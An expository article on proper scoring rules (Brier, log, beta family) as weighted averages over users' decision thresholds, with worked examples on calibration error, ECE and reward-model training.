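# Choosing a proper scoring rule for reward models and calibration metrics when the users are unknown

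## Probabilities, calibration and proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function that scores a forecast probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, economists to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians and machine-learning engineers to fit models. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these uses.

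Choosing a scoring rule is difficult without knowing how the probabilities will be used. Suppose a company trains a model to estimate the probability that a skin lesion is malignant, and sells it to clinics. One clinic orders a biopsy whenever the probability exceeds 2 percent. Another, short of surgeons, uses a threshold of 20 percent. The company knows neither threshold, and some of the clinics that will buy the model do not exist yet. It still has to choose one score for training the model and one, perhaps the same, for deciding whether next year's version is better. In practice, people mostly choose out of habit. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that people use one of a few standard rules, and that there is far less research on how to choose among the acceptable rules than on which rules are acceptable.

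### What makes a rule proper

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let q be the forecast probability that it happens. A scoring rule S(q, y) turns the pair into a number. Some authors treat that number as a reward, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Here it is a loss, so lower is better, except where a score serves explicitly as a reward. If the true probability is p, the forecaster who reports q expects to lose

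p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other report does.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute loss |y − q| as an example. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives 0.30, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating. Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau, worried about this sort of behavior, with forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what they thought would happen.

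Strict propriety matters just as much for statistical models as for human forecasters, who might be tempted to misreport their beliefs. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that under a strictly proper rule, only the model whose distribution matches the data gets the best expected score, so the average score also works as a training loss.

### The Brier score and the log score

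The two rules that matter most here are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952) proposed the logarithmic score and linked it to information theory.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (q − y)². (Brier himself summed it over both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice today's.) Its expected value is

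p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, and it vanishes at q = p and nowhere else.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln q if the event occurs, −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Machine-learning texts call it log loss or cross-entropy. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and differentiating with respect to q gives

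(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

This slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

Both rules leave some expected loss that no forecaster can avoid, because the event itself is uncertain. The extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p is called the rule's divergence. It is (q − p)² for the Brier score, and for the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

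The log score and the Brier score behave very differently near 0 and 1. For small errors, the KL divergence, which is the expected excess penalty under the log score, is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). An error of a given size is therefore penalized about 25 times as heavily at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, whereas the Brier penalty is the same at both. If a forecast gives probability 0 to an event that happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score.

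### Why the choice matters once forecasts are imperfect

The divergence of a strictly proper scoring rule is zero when the forecast matches the true distribution and positive otherwise. So if one of the competing forecasts is perfect, every such rule ranks it first. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) points out that the rules can rank the forecasts differently when none is perfect.

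Which of two models is better can depend on which of the two clinics uses it. Suppose 10 percent of a group of patients have a malignant lesion, and model A gives them a probability of 1 percent while model B gives them 25 percent. Model A has the lower Brier divergence (0.008 versus 0.023), but model B has the lower KL divergence (0.072 versus 0.144). Both rankings are valid, because each model leads to the wrong decision at one of the clinics. The clinic with the 2 percent threshold ought to biopsy these patients, but would send them home if it used model A. The clinic with the 20 percent threshold ought to hold off, but would operate if it used model B.

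More data would not help, since these are already expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper rules rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, and they see no way to avoid this.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) shows that the ranking of two forecasts is the same under every proper scoring rule if three conditions all hold: one forecaster has all of the other's information and more, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. Patton regards this dependence as the normal case, and it is hard to think of a trained neural network that meets all three conditions.

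Several of his examples, including the next two, score forecasts of an average using the family of losses that the true average minimises. They broadly apply to probability forecasts too, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, is the probability of a yes.

When a model is too simple for its data, different losses can lead to different forecasts. For example, suppose the outcome is the square of a predictor plus noise, and the forecaster fits a straight line. Squared error gives a line with intercept 0 and slope 2. A loss that weights errors at low forecasts more heavily gives intercept 0.75 and slope 1, and one that weights errors at high forecasts more heavily gives intercept −3 and slope 4. Each line is the best available under its own loss, and each fits a different part of the curve. With a correct model, all these losses would give the same answer. *Optimal probabilistic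 forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) studied fitting a forecast using the same score that will later be used to evaluate it. The paper found that the advantage of doing this grows as the model gets more wrong, provided that the model stays compatible enough with the data.

When data are scarce, the choice of loss can also change which model scores better. Patton compares a correct model with five lagged terms against a cruder one with two, both estimated from 36 months of data. The correct model scores better under losses close to squared error, but the cruder one scores better under losses that treat over- and under-prediction more unequally, because the correct model's extra estimation error then outweighs the benefit of its better form.

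Scoring rules also disagree because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If q is the predicted probability and p the true one, the slope of the expected Brier score is 2(q − p), while that of the expected log score is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The two rules therefore weight errors differently, and a run that ends early leaves different errors uncorrected depending on the rule used.

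Evidence from human forecasters is mixed on how much the choice of scoring rule affects rankings. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten members of the public who had all given probabilities for the same 21 questions about world events. The rankings by Brier score and by log score had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under the log score because of extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Earlier studies cited by Merkle and Steyvers had mostly found that the popular rules give similar rankings, though individuals could move many places. Ten people and 21 questions make a small sample, and a couple of confident wrong forecasts can ruin anyone's log score, so the 0.15 shows that large reversals happen but is not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

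Merkle and Steyvers report that Selten objected to the logarithmic score because a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes the average infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are. Johnstone defended the score because it matches the fortunes of a gambler with logarithmic utility for wealth.

That defence relies on a person whose stakes fit the rule, and such a person exists for every proper rule. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version of a result known since Savage (1971), that a loss is a proper scoring rule if and only if it measures what some decision-maker loses by acting on the forecast. No proper rule is therefore neutral. For yes-or-no events, each rule amounts to a set of weights on the thresholds at which users act, so a developer who adopts a rule out of habit also adopts its weights.

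### Calibration and refinement

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it snows on 90 percent of the days for which she gave a 90 percent chance of snow, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Brier's forecasters were not calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts he tabulated, it rained on only about half the occasions when they had put the chance at 80 percent or more.

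A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless, for example by saying "30 percent" every morning in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days. Brier noted that one also needs to know how often the forecasts fall near 0 or 1, where they are most useful. Refinement captures this. It is the loss that would remain if each forecast were replaced with the frequency that follows it, and it falls as the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

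A score combines the two. Suppose that in the same rainy place the barometer is high on half the days and low on the other half, and that it rains on 10 percent of the high-barometer days and 50 percent of the low-barometer days. A second forecaster reads the barometer but overstates the risk, saying 15 percent when it is high and 60 percent when it is low.

| | Always says 30% | Says 15% or 60% |
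|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | Yes | No |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.525 |

The miscalibrated forecaster scores better under both rules. Reading the barometer lowers her Brier loss by 0.040, and her overstatement raises it by only 0.006. So a good score does not establish good calibration, and a model's score can improve while its calibration gets worse.

Some users would do worse with the second forecaster. Someone who should act only above 55 percent will act on every low-barometer day if he trusts that forecaster, although the true chance is 50 percent. With the constant forecast of 30 percent, he would correctly have stayed at home. Calibration protects against this harm, which is one reason people measure it separately, often with the expected calibration error, an average gap between forecast and frequency. But the constant forecaster gets a perfect result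 on that metric. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows.

### Reward models

The same questions arise in training language models on human preferences. A reward model is a model that developers train to score responses, usually from comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards,

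P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that the annotator picks A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Because this is a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event, any proper scoring rule can score it, though the log score is the customary training loss. The model behind the forecast may well be too simple. If annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce that pattern. Some users also apply thresholds to the forecast, such as an engineer who keeps only the pairs on which the model is at least 90 percent sure.

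### Three meanings of "type"

Economists call whatever is private to a person that person's type. Work on scoring rules uses the word for different people, so readers can easily mistake a result about one person's type for a result about another's.

A user's type is a threshold, the probability above which they should act. Someone who loses 1 unit by acting needlessly and 9 by failing to act when it mattered should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. From here on, "type distribution" means the distribution of users over these thresholds, except where the text explicitly refers to forecasters or annotators.

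A forecaster's type is the information behind the forecast. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who has additional information and uses it optimally attains a better expected score. This ranks two forecasters only when one has all of the other's information and more. When each has information the other lacks, either can rank first, depending on the loss function. Patton gives the example of one forecaster who observes small, regular shocks and another who observes a rare crisis signal, each using that information optimally.

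An annotator's type is their set of preferences. Suppose half of the annotators always prefer the shorter of two responses and the other half always prefer the longer. A reward model that gives the shorter response a 0.5 probability of being preferred in every such pair is calibrated over the whole pool but wrong about each annotator, for whom the correct probability is 0 or 1.

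## Each scoring rule as an average over decision thresholds

A proper scoring rule adds up the losses from users' mistakes at different decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1.

### What a wrong forecast costs one user

Suppose a user must either act or do nothing before she learns whether an event will happen. If her threshold is c, her loss is c for a false alarm (acting when the event does not happen), 1 − c for a miss (doing nothing when it does), and 0 otherwise.

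Other two-action problems reduce to the same form. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that 1 can't affect her choice and can be subtracted. This leaves a loss of 2 for a needless umbrella and 3 for a missing one. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 0.4 and 0.6, so her threshold for taking the umbrella is a 0.4 probability of rain. Levinstein calls this sum the stakes. It doesn't affect what Alice should do, but it matters when her losses are added to other people's.

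If the true probability is p, acting costs the user (1 − p)c on average, and doing nothing costs her p(1 − c). The difference is

(1 − p)c − p(1 − c) = c − p.

So acting is cheaper exactly when p is above c, and the wrong choice costs |p − c| more than the right one. The user does not know p, however. She acts if the forecast q exceeds c, and this leads her astray only if her threshold falls between the forecast and the truth. Her regret is therefore

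|p − c| if c lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise.

For the patients with a 10 percent chance of malignancy, model A predicted 1 percent and model B predicted 25 percent. The clinic with the 2 percent threshold has a regret of 0.08 per patient if it uses model A and none if it uses model B. The clinic with the 20 percent threshold has no regret with model A and a regret of 0.10 per patient with model B. A clinic with a 50 percent threshold would correctly do nothing with either model, so it has no regret.

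*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two costs but measures regret against a different baseline, a user who knows the outcome in advance. This regret includes costs that no forecaster could have prevented. Summing it over thresholds gives a scoring rule's expected loss, whereas summing regret relative to a user who knows only the true probability gives the rule's divergence.

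### Adding up the users

A single user's loss is already a scoring rule. It is proper, because no forecast gives the user a lower expected loss than the true probability, but not strictly proper, because other forecasts can do equally well. For example, Alice makes the same decision for every forecast above 0.4, so all of them give her the same loss.

The misclassification rate is a rule of this kind. It is twice the loss to a user whose threshold is 0.5, so accuracy measures how well a model serves that one type of user. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classification reported accuracy. Accuracy can miss differences between forecasts that matter to users with other thresholds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine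 reports of 0.3 and 0.8 by several formulas and get values from 0.55 to 0.86, four of which lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. For a user who should act only above 0.7, the decision depends on which formula produced the forecast.

To cover more users, one can add up their costs, giving each threshold c a weight w(c). A forecast of q leads every user with a threshold below q to act and everyone else to do nothing. The total costs are then

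S(q, 0) = ∫ c · w(c) dc, for c from 0 to q (false alarms),

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) · w(c) dc, for c from q to 1 (misses).

The divergence adds up regret in the same way. Only the users between the truth and the forecast contribute:

D(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| · w(c) dc, for c between p and q.

Any such sum is proper, because reporting the true probability minimizes every user's expected loss. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of this kind.

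For a smooth rule the argument is short. Write S′ for the slope of the loss as q changes. Honest reporting can be optimal only if the expected loss is flat at q = p, so

p · S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S′(p, 0) = 0.

This has to hold for every p, so S′(q, 0)/q and −S′(q, 1)/(1 − q) are the same function of q, which we call the weight w(q). The slope of the expected loss is then (q − p) · w(q). The weight cannot be negative anywhere, because a forecaster could then lower her expected loss by moving her report away from p. Integrating S′(q, 0) and S′(q, 1) gives back the totals for false alarms and misses.

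Flores and colleagues trace this result through three works. Shuford, Albert and Massengill wrote proper scoring rules as integrals in 1966, and Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of exchange in 1971. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish recognized the integral as a sum over two-action decisions with different losses.

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) states the conditions for writing a proper scoring rule as a weighted average over decision thresholds. A perfect forecast must score zero, which can usually be arranged by subtracting a constant. For the result to extend to forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, the penalty for missing an event, multiplied by the event's probability, must also approach zero as that probability does. The log score meets this condition even though its penalty has no upper limit. For a rule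 that jumps, such as the misclassification rate, some of the weight is concentrated on a single threshold.

The rule is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight. If some interval had zero weight, a forecaster whose true probability lay inside it could report any other number in the interval without penalty. Scores that give zero weight to a range of implausible thresholds are therefore not strictly proper.

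Savage's version of the result is easier to see in a plot of a forecaster's lowest achievable expected loss against the true probability p. For the Brier score this loss is p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at 0.5. The expected loss from always reporting the same q is a straight line that touches the arch at q and lies above it everywhere else. The divergence is the gap between the line and the arch. This gap grows faster where the arch bends more sharply, and the weight w(c) is the amount of bending at c, measured as minus the second derivative. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses this curvature to model someone who must settle on one belief before knowing which of many decisions it will inform.

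By the converse result, weighting the decision thresholds and integrating the loss over them gives a proper scoring rule. Researchers have used this method to design scores for a known range of thresholds and to design rewards for language models that state their confidence.

### What the weights count

In Levinstein's account, the weight w(c) is the density of users with threshold c multiplied by their average stakes. A thousand people with a dollar each at risk therefore contribute as much to the weight as one person with a thousand dollars at risk.

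A type distribution determines a scoring rule only once the users' costs are also specified. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each user's costs for a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, the weight is constant. Now suppose that thresholds are still spread evenly, but a miss costs everyone 1 and only the cost of a false alarm varies. A false alarm must then cost a user with threshold c c/(1 − c), so her two costs add up to 1/(1 − c), which is also the weight. Integrating over thresholds gives a forecast q a loss of 1 − q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) − q if it does not. This rule is strictly proper, but it is neither the Brier score nor the log score. Its loss is unbounded for overconfident forecasts of "yes" but never exceeds 1 for a confident "no".

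Flores and colleagues defend making the costs of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1 with a medical example. Patients may agree on how bad an untreated cancer would be but disagree about how bad the treatment is. If the untreated cancer costs everyone 1 and treatment costs c whether or not it was needed, a false alarm costs c. A miss costs 1 − c, because the patient suffers the full harm but avoids the treatment. The argument is plausible for that case, but Flores and colleagues acknowledge that it fails where the harm of a miss varies between users, or where acting costs more in one outcome than in the other.

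### The weights of the Brier score and the log score

The slope of a proper rule's expected loss is (q − p) · w(q), so dividing the slope by q − p gives the weight. The expected Brier score has slope 2(q − p), so its weight is 2 at every threshold. The expected log score has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so its weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)).

Integration confirms both. For the Brier score, suppose the forecast q is too high. The users between p and q have regret c − p, which rises from 0 at the truth to q − p at the forecast. With a weight of 2,

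∫ 2(c − p) dc, for c from p to q, equals (q − p)².

The same calculation works when the forecast is too low.

A population spread evenly over the thresholds has a density of 1, not 2. If its members lose c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, their average regret is (q − p)²/2 and their average loss is half the Brier score. Reid and Williamson's list of rules includes this factor of one half. A theorem in Flores and colleagues omits it and equates the Brier score with the uniform average, although their proof ends with twice that average. To check this factor, suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.25. Users with thresholds of 0.5 or more do nothing and lose 1 − c, which averages 0.125 over the whole population.

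The missing factor does not affect which of two models has the better Brier score, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as an average loss or compares it with the log score, whose corresponding formula needs no correction. Levinstein gives an example with stakes of 2, in which the Brier score equals the average loss exactly. A ticket pays $2 if the event happens, and its price is drawn at random between $0 and $2. Someone who buys whenever the price is below $2 times her forecast loses, on average, the Brier score in dollars compared with someone who knows the outcome.

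For the log score, the weight cancels one of the factors in each total. A miss costs 1 − c, which the weight turns into 1/c, and adding this up from q to 1 gives −ln q. A false alarm costs c, which the weight turns into 1/(1 − c), and adding this up from 0 to q gives −ln(1 − q). For the divergence, again with a forecast that is too high, the weighted regret splits into two simple fractions:

(c − p)/(c(1 − c)) = (1 − p)/(1 − c) − p/c.

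Integrating from p to q gives (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p ln(p/q), which is the KL divergence.

The log score's weight is uniform over the log-odds of the threshold. Log-odds run from minus infinity to infinity, so the total weight is infinite. No rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution, and it therefore does not describe any ordinary population. The weight between two thresholds a and b is the difference between their log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)). Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 have a total weight of 4.4. Those from 0.001 to 0.01 have 2.3, as do those from 0.0001 to 0.001, and each further tenfold step toward zero adds about 2.3 more.

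A real population could produce the log score's weights only if its average stakes were infinite. For instance, if thresholds were spread evenly, a user with threshold c would have to lose 1/c from a miss and 1/(1 − c) from a false alarm, so a user with a threshold of 0.001 would lose 1,000 from a miss. This is also why the log score can give an infinite penalty. If the forecast is 0 and the event happens, every user has failed to act, and their losses of 1/c add up to infinity because thresholds can be arbitrarily close to zero. Under the Brier score, the same users' losses add up to 1.

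Whether the Brier score looks more even-handed than the log score depends on the scale. The Brier score spreads its weights evenly over probabilities, but Flores and colleagues point out that such weights are bunched around even odds when plotted against log-odds. Someone who thinks of users as people for whom a miss is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm may find the log score's weights more natural. Neither scale is privileged, so deciding to treat all users equally doesn't settle which score to use.

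### Two equal errors about a rare event

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.01, and one model reports 0.001 while another reports 0.019. Both are off by 0.009, so the Brier score penalizes them equally, but the log score penalizes the low report more than five times as heavily.

| | Report of 0.001 | Report of 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of the misled users | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.019 |
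| Their mistake | Fail to act | Act needlessly |
| Squared error | 0.000081 | 0.000081 |
| KL divergence | 0.0141 | 0.0026 |
| Total log weight of these users | 2.31 | 0.65 |

For every user misled by the low report, there is another misled by the high report whose threshold is as far above 0.01 as the first user's is below it. With costs of c and 1 − c, the two users have the same regret, so the whole difference in KL divergence comes from the weights. The log score gives a threshold of 0.001 a weight of about 1,001 and a threshold of 0.019 a weight of about 54.

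Most of the gap comes from users for whom a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm. A user with a threshold of 0.002 would accept 499 false alarms to avoid one miss. Users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.002 account for 42 percent of the low report's KL divergence, but only 21 percent of its squared error. There may be many such users if the forecast is about a serious infection and the action is a cheap test, but there may be none if the action is surgery, in which case the log score penalizes the low report for harm that no user would suffer.

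The small-error approximation to the KL divergence gives 0.0041 for both reports, too low for one and too high for the other, because it ignores how the weight changes between p and q. When events are rare, an error that looks small can span thresholds with very different weights.

### The beta family

The Brier score and the log score both belong to a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The weights are

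w(c) = c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1).

Up to a constant factor, this weight is the density of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Setting α = β = 1 makes the weight constant, which gives the Brier score up to a factor of 2. As α and β both approach 0, the weight approaches 1/(c(1 − c)), which is the weight for the log score.

As α and β shrink toward 0, the score approaches the log score only if the weights are not normalized. When α and β are positive, the weights have a finite total, and dividing by it turns them into a probability distribution over thresholds. If one does this before taking the limit, nearly all the users end up at thresholds close to 0 or 1, and the score of any fixed forecast strictly between 0 and 1 shrinks to 0.

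*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) also considers negative values of α and β. It shows that boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, implicitly uses a proper scoring rule with α = β = −1/2. This table shows how much weight several members of the family give a user with a threshold of 0.01, relative to a user with a threshold of 0.5.

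| Rule | α and β | Weight at 0.01 relative to 0.5 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's proposal | 2, 2 | 0.04 | Finite |
| Brier score | 1, 1 | 1 | Finite |
| Log score | 0, 0 (limit) | 25 | Infinite |
| Boosting loss | −1/2, −1/2 | 127 | Infinite |

In 2009, Hand recommended the weights in the top row to emphasize users whose two costs are similar, according to Flores and colleagues. Raising α and β together beyond 2 concentrates the weight further, until in the limit only the threshold of 0.5 counts and the rule amounts to the misclassification rate. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives the same family by modeling uncertain error costs with a beta distribution and using the expected cost as the training loss.

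Boosting works well in practice. Buja and colleagues suspect that this is because the models it builds are flexible, and despite the lopsided weights in its loss. Fitting prioritizes accuracy where the weight is greatest, so the weights matter most for a model too simple to be accurate everywhere, such as a linear one.

When α and β differ, the rule treats the two kinds of error differently. With α = 1 and β = 3, the weight is (1 − c)², so a threshold of 0.1 counts 81 times as much as one of 0.9. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses α = 2 and β = 4, alongside the Brier and log scores, to grade the success probability a language-model agent reports at each step of a task. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight peaks at a threshold of 0.25, which would suit overseers who let an agent continue if its chance of success is better than about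 one in four.

However, the location of the peak depends on whether the weight is plotted against probability or log-odds. Flores and colleagues cite α = 2 and β = 8 as an example of a proposal by Zhu and colleagues. With these values, the weight is greatest at a threshold of 0.125 when plotted against probability and 0.20 when plotted against log-odds. An expert asked for "the most typical threshold" could have either in mind. The family also requires a choice of how spread out the thresholds should be, and Flores and colleagues doubt that experts can specify this.

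### Whose thresholds the weights resemble

A real user's losses may not match any of the named rules. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent matters to him because he would pay quite a bit for insurance at 1 percent, so in that range his losses behave much like the log score. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million does not matter to him at all, but the log score gives the thresholds in that range about as much total weight as those between 1 and 10 percent.

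He wants the opposite emphasis for rain, because his decisions about umbrellas and picnics depend on whether rain is more likely than not, and hardly ever on whether its probability is above 5 percent. He suggests the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, whose weight at threshold c is 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)^(3/2). This gives a threshold of 0.5 nearly three times the weight of one close to 0 or 1. On this view, the right rule depends on both the question and the person, so a score for a set of forecasts should use different weights for different questions.

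Evaluators can also let the weights depend on the model being tested without noticing. A common measure of classifiers is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. Flores and colleagues restate Hand's result that, for calibrated models, the AUC falls in proportion to the average loss to users whose thresholds are distributed like the model's own forecasts. A model that mostly forecasts around 5 percent is therefore tested on users with thresholds around 5 percent, while a model with more widely spread forecasts is tested on users with more widely spread thresholds. Hand objected that the relative harm of missing a cancer then depends on which model is being tested. A fixed scoring rule applies the same weights to every model, though those weights may be wrong for the users.

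## Measuring calibration with a chosen scoring rule

Each proper scoring rule comes with its own measure of calibration, so a developer who picks a rule for unknown users also picks what will count as good calibration. To find that measure, take all the cases in which a model gave the forecast q, and let f be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The average score over these cases is

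f · S(q, 1) + (1 − f) · S(q, 0).

This is also the expected loss from reporting q when the true probability is f. Reporting f would give the lowest possible loss, and the excess is the divergence D(f, q). Averaging over all the model's forecasts gives

average score = average of D(f, q) + average loss from reporting f.

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, credit this result to Bröcker (2009). For the Brier score it reads

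average of (q − f)² + average of f(1 − f),

and for the log score

average of [f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q))] + average of [−f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)].

The two rain forecasters illustrate the split. One always says 30 percent. The other reads the barometer and says 15 percent when the true frequency is 10 percent, and 60 percent when it is 50 percent.

| Score and forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Total |
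|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, always 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier, 15% or 60% | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.176 |
| Log, always 30% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Log, 15% or 60% | 0.016 | 0.509 | 0.525 |

The calibration error is the amount by which the score would fall if each forecast were replaced with how often the event happens when the model gives that forecast. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that no other relabeling of the forecasts lowers the score more, whichever proper rule is used. For the users whose thresholds the rule weights, the calibration error is the extra loss from taking the model's forecasts at face value.

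Relabeling cannot recover information that the model has discarded. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90 percent chance of the event and one with a 10 percent chance, and a model that predicts 50 percent for both. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from grouping the two kinds together and 0.09 from real uncertainty. Under the log score, the grouping accounts for 0.37 out of 0.69. Both sources of loss are part of the refinement term, so a calibration measure does not detect them. Removing the loss from grouping requires a model that distinguishes the two kinds, and reducing the loss from real uncertainty requires better data.

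### The rule decides which error looks worse

Suppose a model's cases fall into two groups of equal size. In the first, the model forecasts 2 percent and the event happens 5 percent of the time. In the second, it forecasts 50 percent and the event happens 55 percent of the time.

| Forecast | Frequency | Absolute gap | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0163 |
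| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

The second group accounts for about three quarters of the calibration error under the Brier score, but the first group does under the log score. If a team had time to fix only one group, the scoring rule would therefore determine which one it fixed.

The same reversal can occur between models. If one model errs only in the first group and another only in the second, the first has the lower Brier calibration error (0.0005 against 0.0013) and the second has the lower log calibration error (0.0025 against 0.0081). Their refinement is identical because both sort the cases into the same groups. Which model is "better calibrated" therefore depends on the scoring rule. The first model misleads users for whom a miss is between 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, while the second misleads users for whom the two are about equally bad. The log score's threshold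 weights put far more emphasis on the first kind of user. Some other calibration measures use the largest loss to any one user instead of averaging over users.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers mostly measure calibration without any scoring rule. The usual metric, the expected calibration error (ECE), divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin it compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event, and it then averages the absolute gaps, counting each bin in proportion to the number of cases in it:

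ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average forecast in bin b − frequency in bin b|.

In the two-group example, the ECE is 0.04. People like the metric because it is in units of probability, so they can read this value as "off by 4 percentage points on average".

ECE is not a scoring rule in the sense used here, proper or otherwise, since it gives no score to a single forecast and outcome. A forecaster who wanted a low ECE would often not report honestly. With unlimited data, the rain forecaster who always gives the base rate has an ECE of zero, and so would one who knew and reported the true probability every day.

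With limited data, a forecaster can expect a worse ECE from honest forecasts than from dishonest ones. Suppose she forecasts for 100 days, half with a high barometer and half with a low one, and correctly says 10 percent or 50 percent depending on the reading. Chance alone will make the observed frequencies differ from her forecasts, and she should expect an ECE of about 0.045. If she ignored the barometer and said 30 percent every day, she should expect about 0.033, because a single large bin is less noisy than two small ones. If she could wait until the end and give the base rate of those 100 days as her forecast for each day, her ECE would be exactly zero.

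Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 41 percent to cases that turn out positive 49 percent of the time, and 49 percent to an equal number that turn out positive 41 percent of the time. Both forecasts fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where the average forecast equals the average frequency, so the ECE is zero.

### Estimating the calibration error

Measuring calibration with a scoring rule avoids the first of these problems only if the evaluator also reports refinement. It does not by itself avoid the second, because nobody observes f. When a model gives a different forecast in nearly every case, each forecast has a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the evaluator has to pool cases to get a frequency.

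Bins are the traditional method here too. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), for example, reports the Brier score's calibration component from bins, using Murphy's 1973 formula. The formula is exact when a model uses only a few distinct forecasts and each has its own bin. Otherwise the estimate has two opposite biases. Wide bins let errors cancel, which makes the model look better calibrated. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by chance. These differences add up because squares and absolute values are never negative, which makes the model look worse. In a perfectly calibrated bin of n_b cases with forecast f, chance contributes about f(1 − f)/n_b to the squared error.

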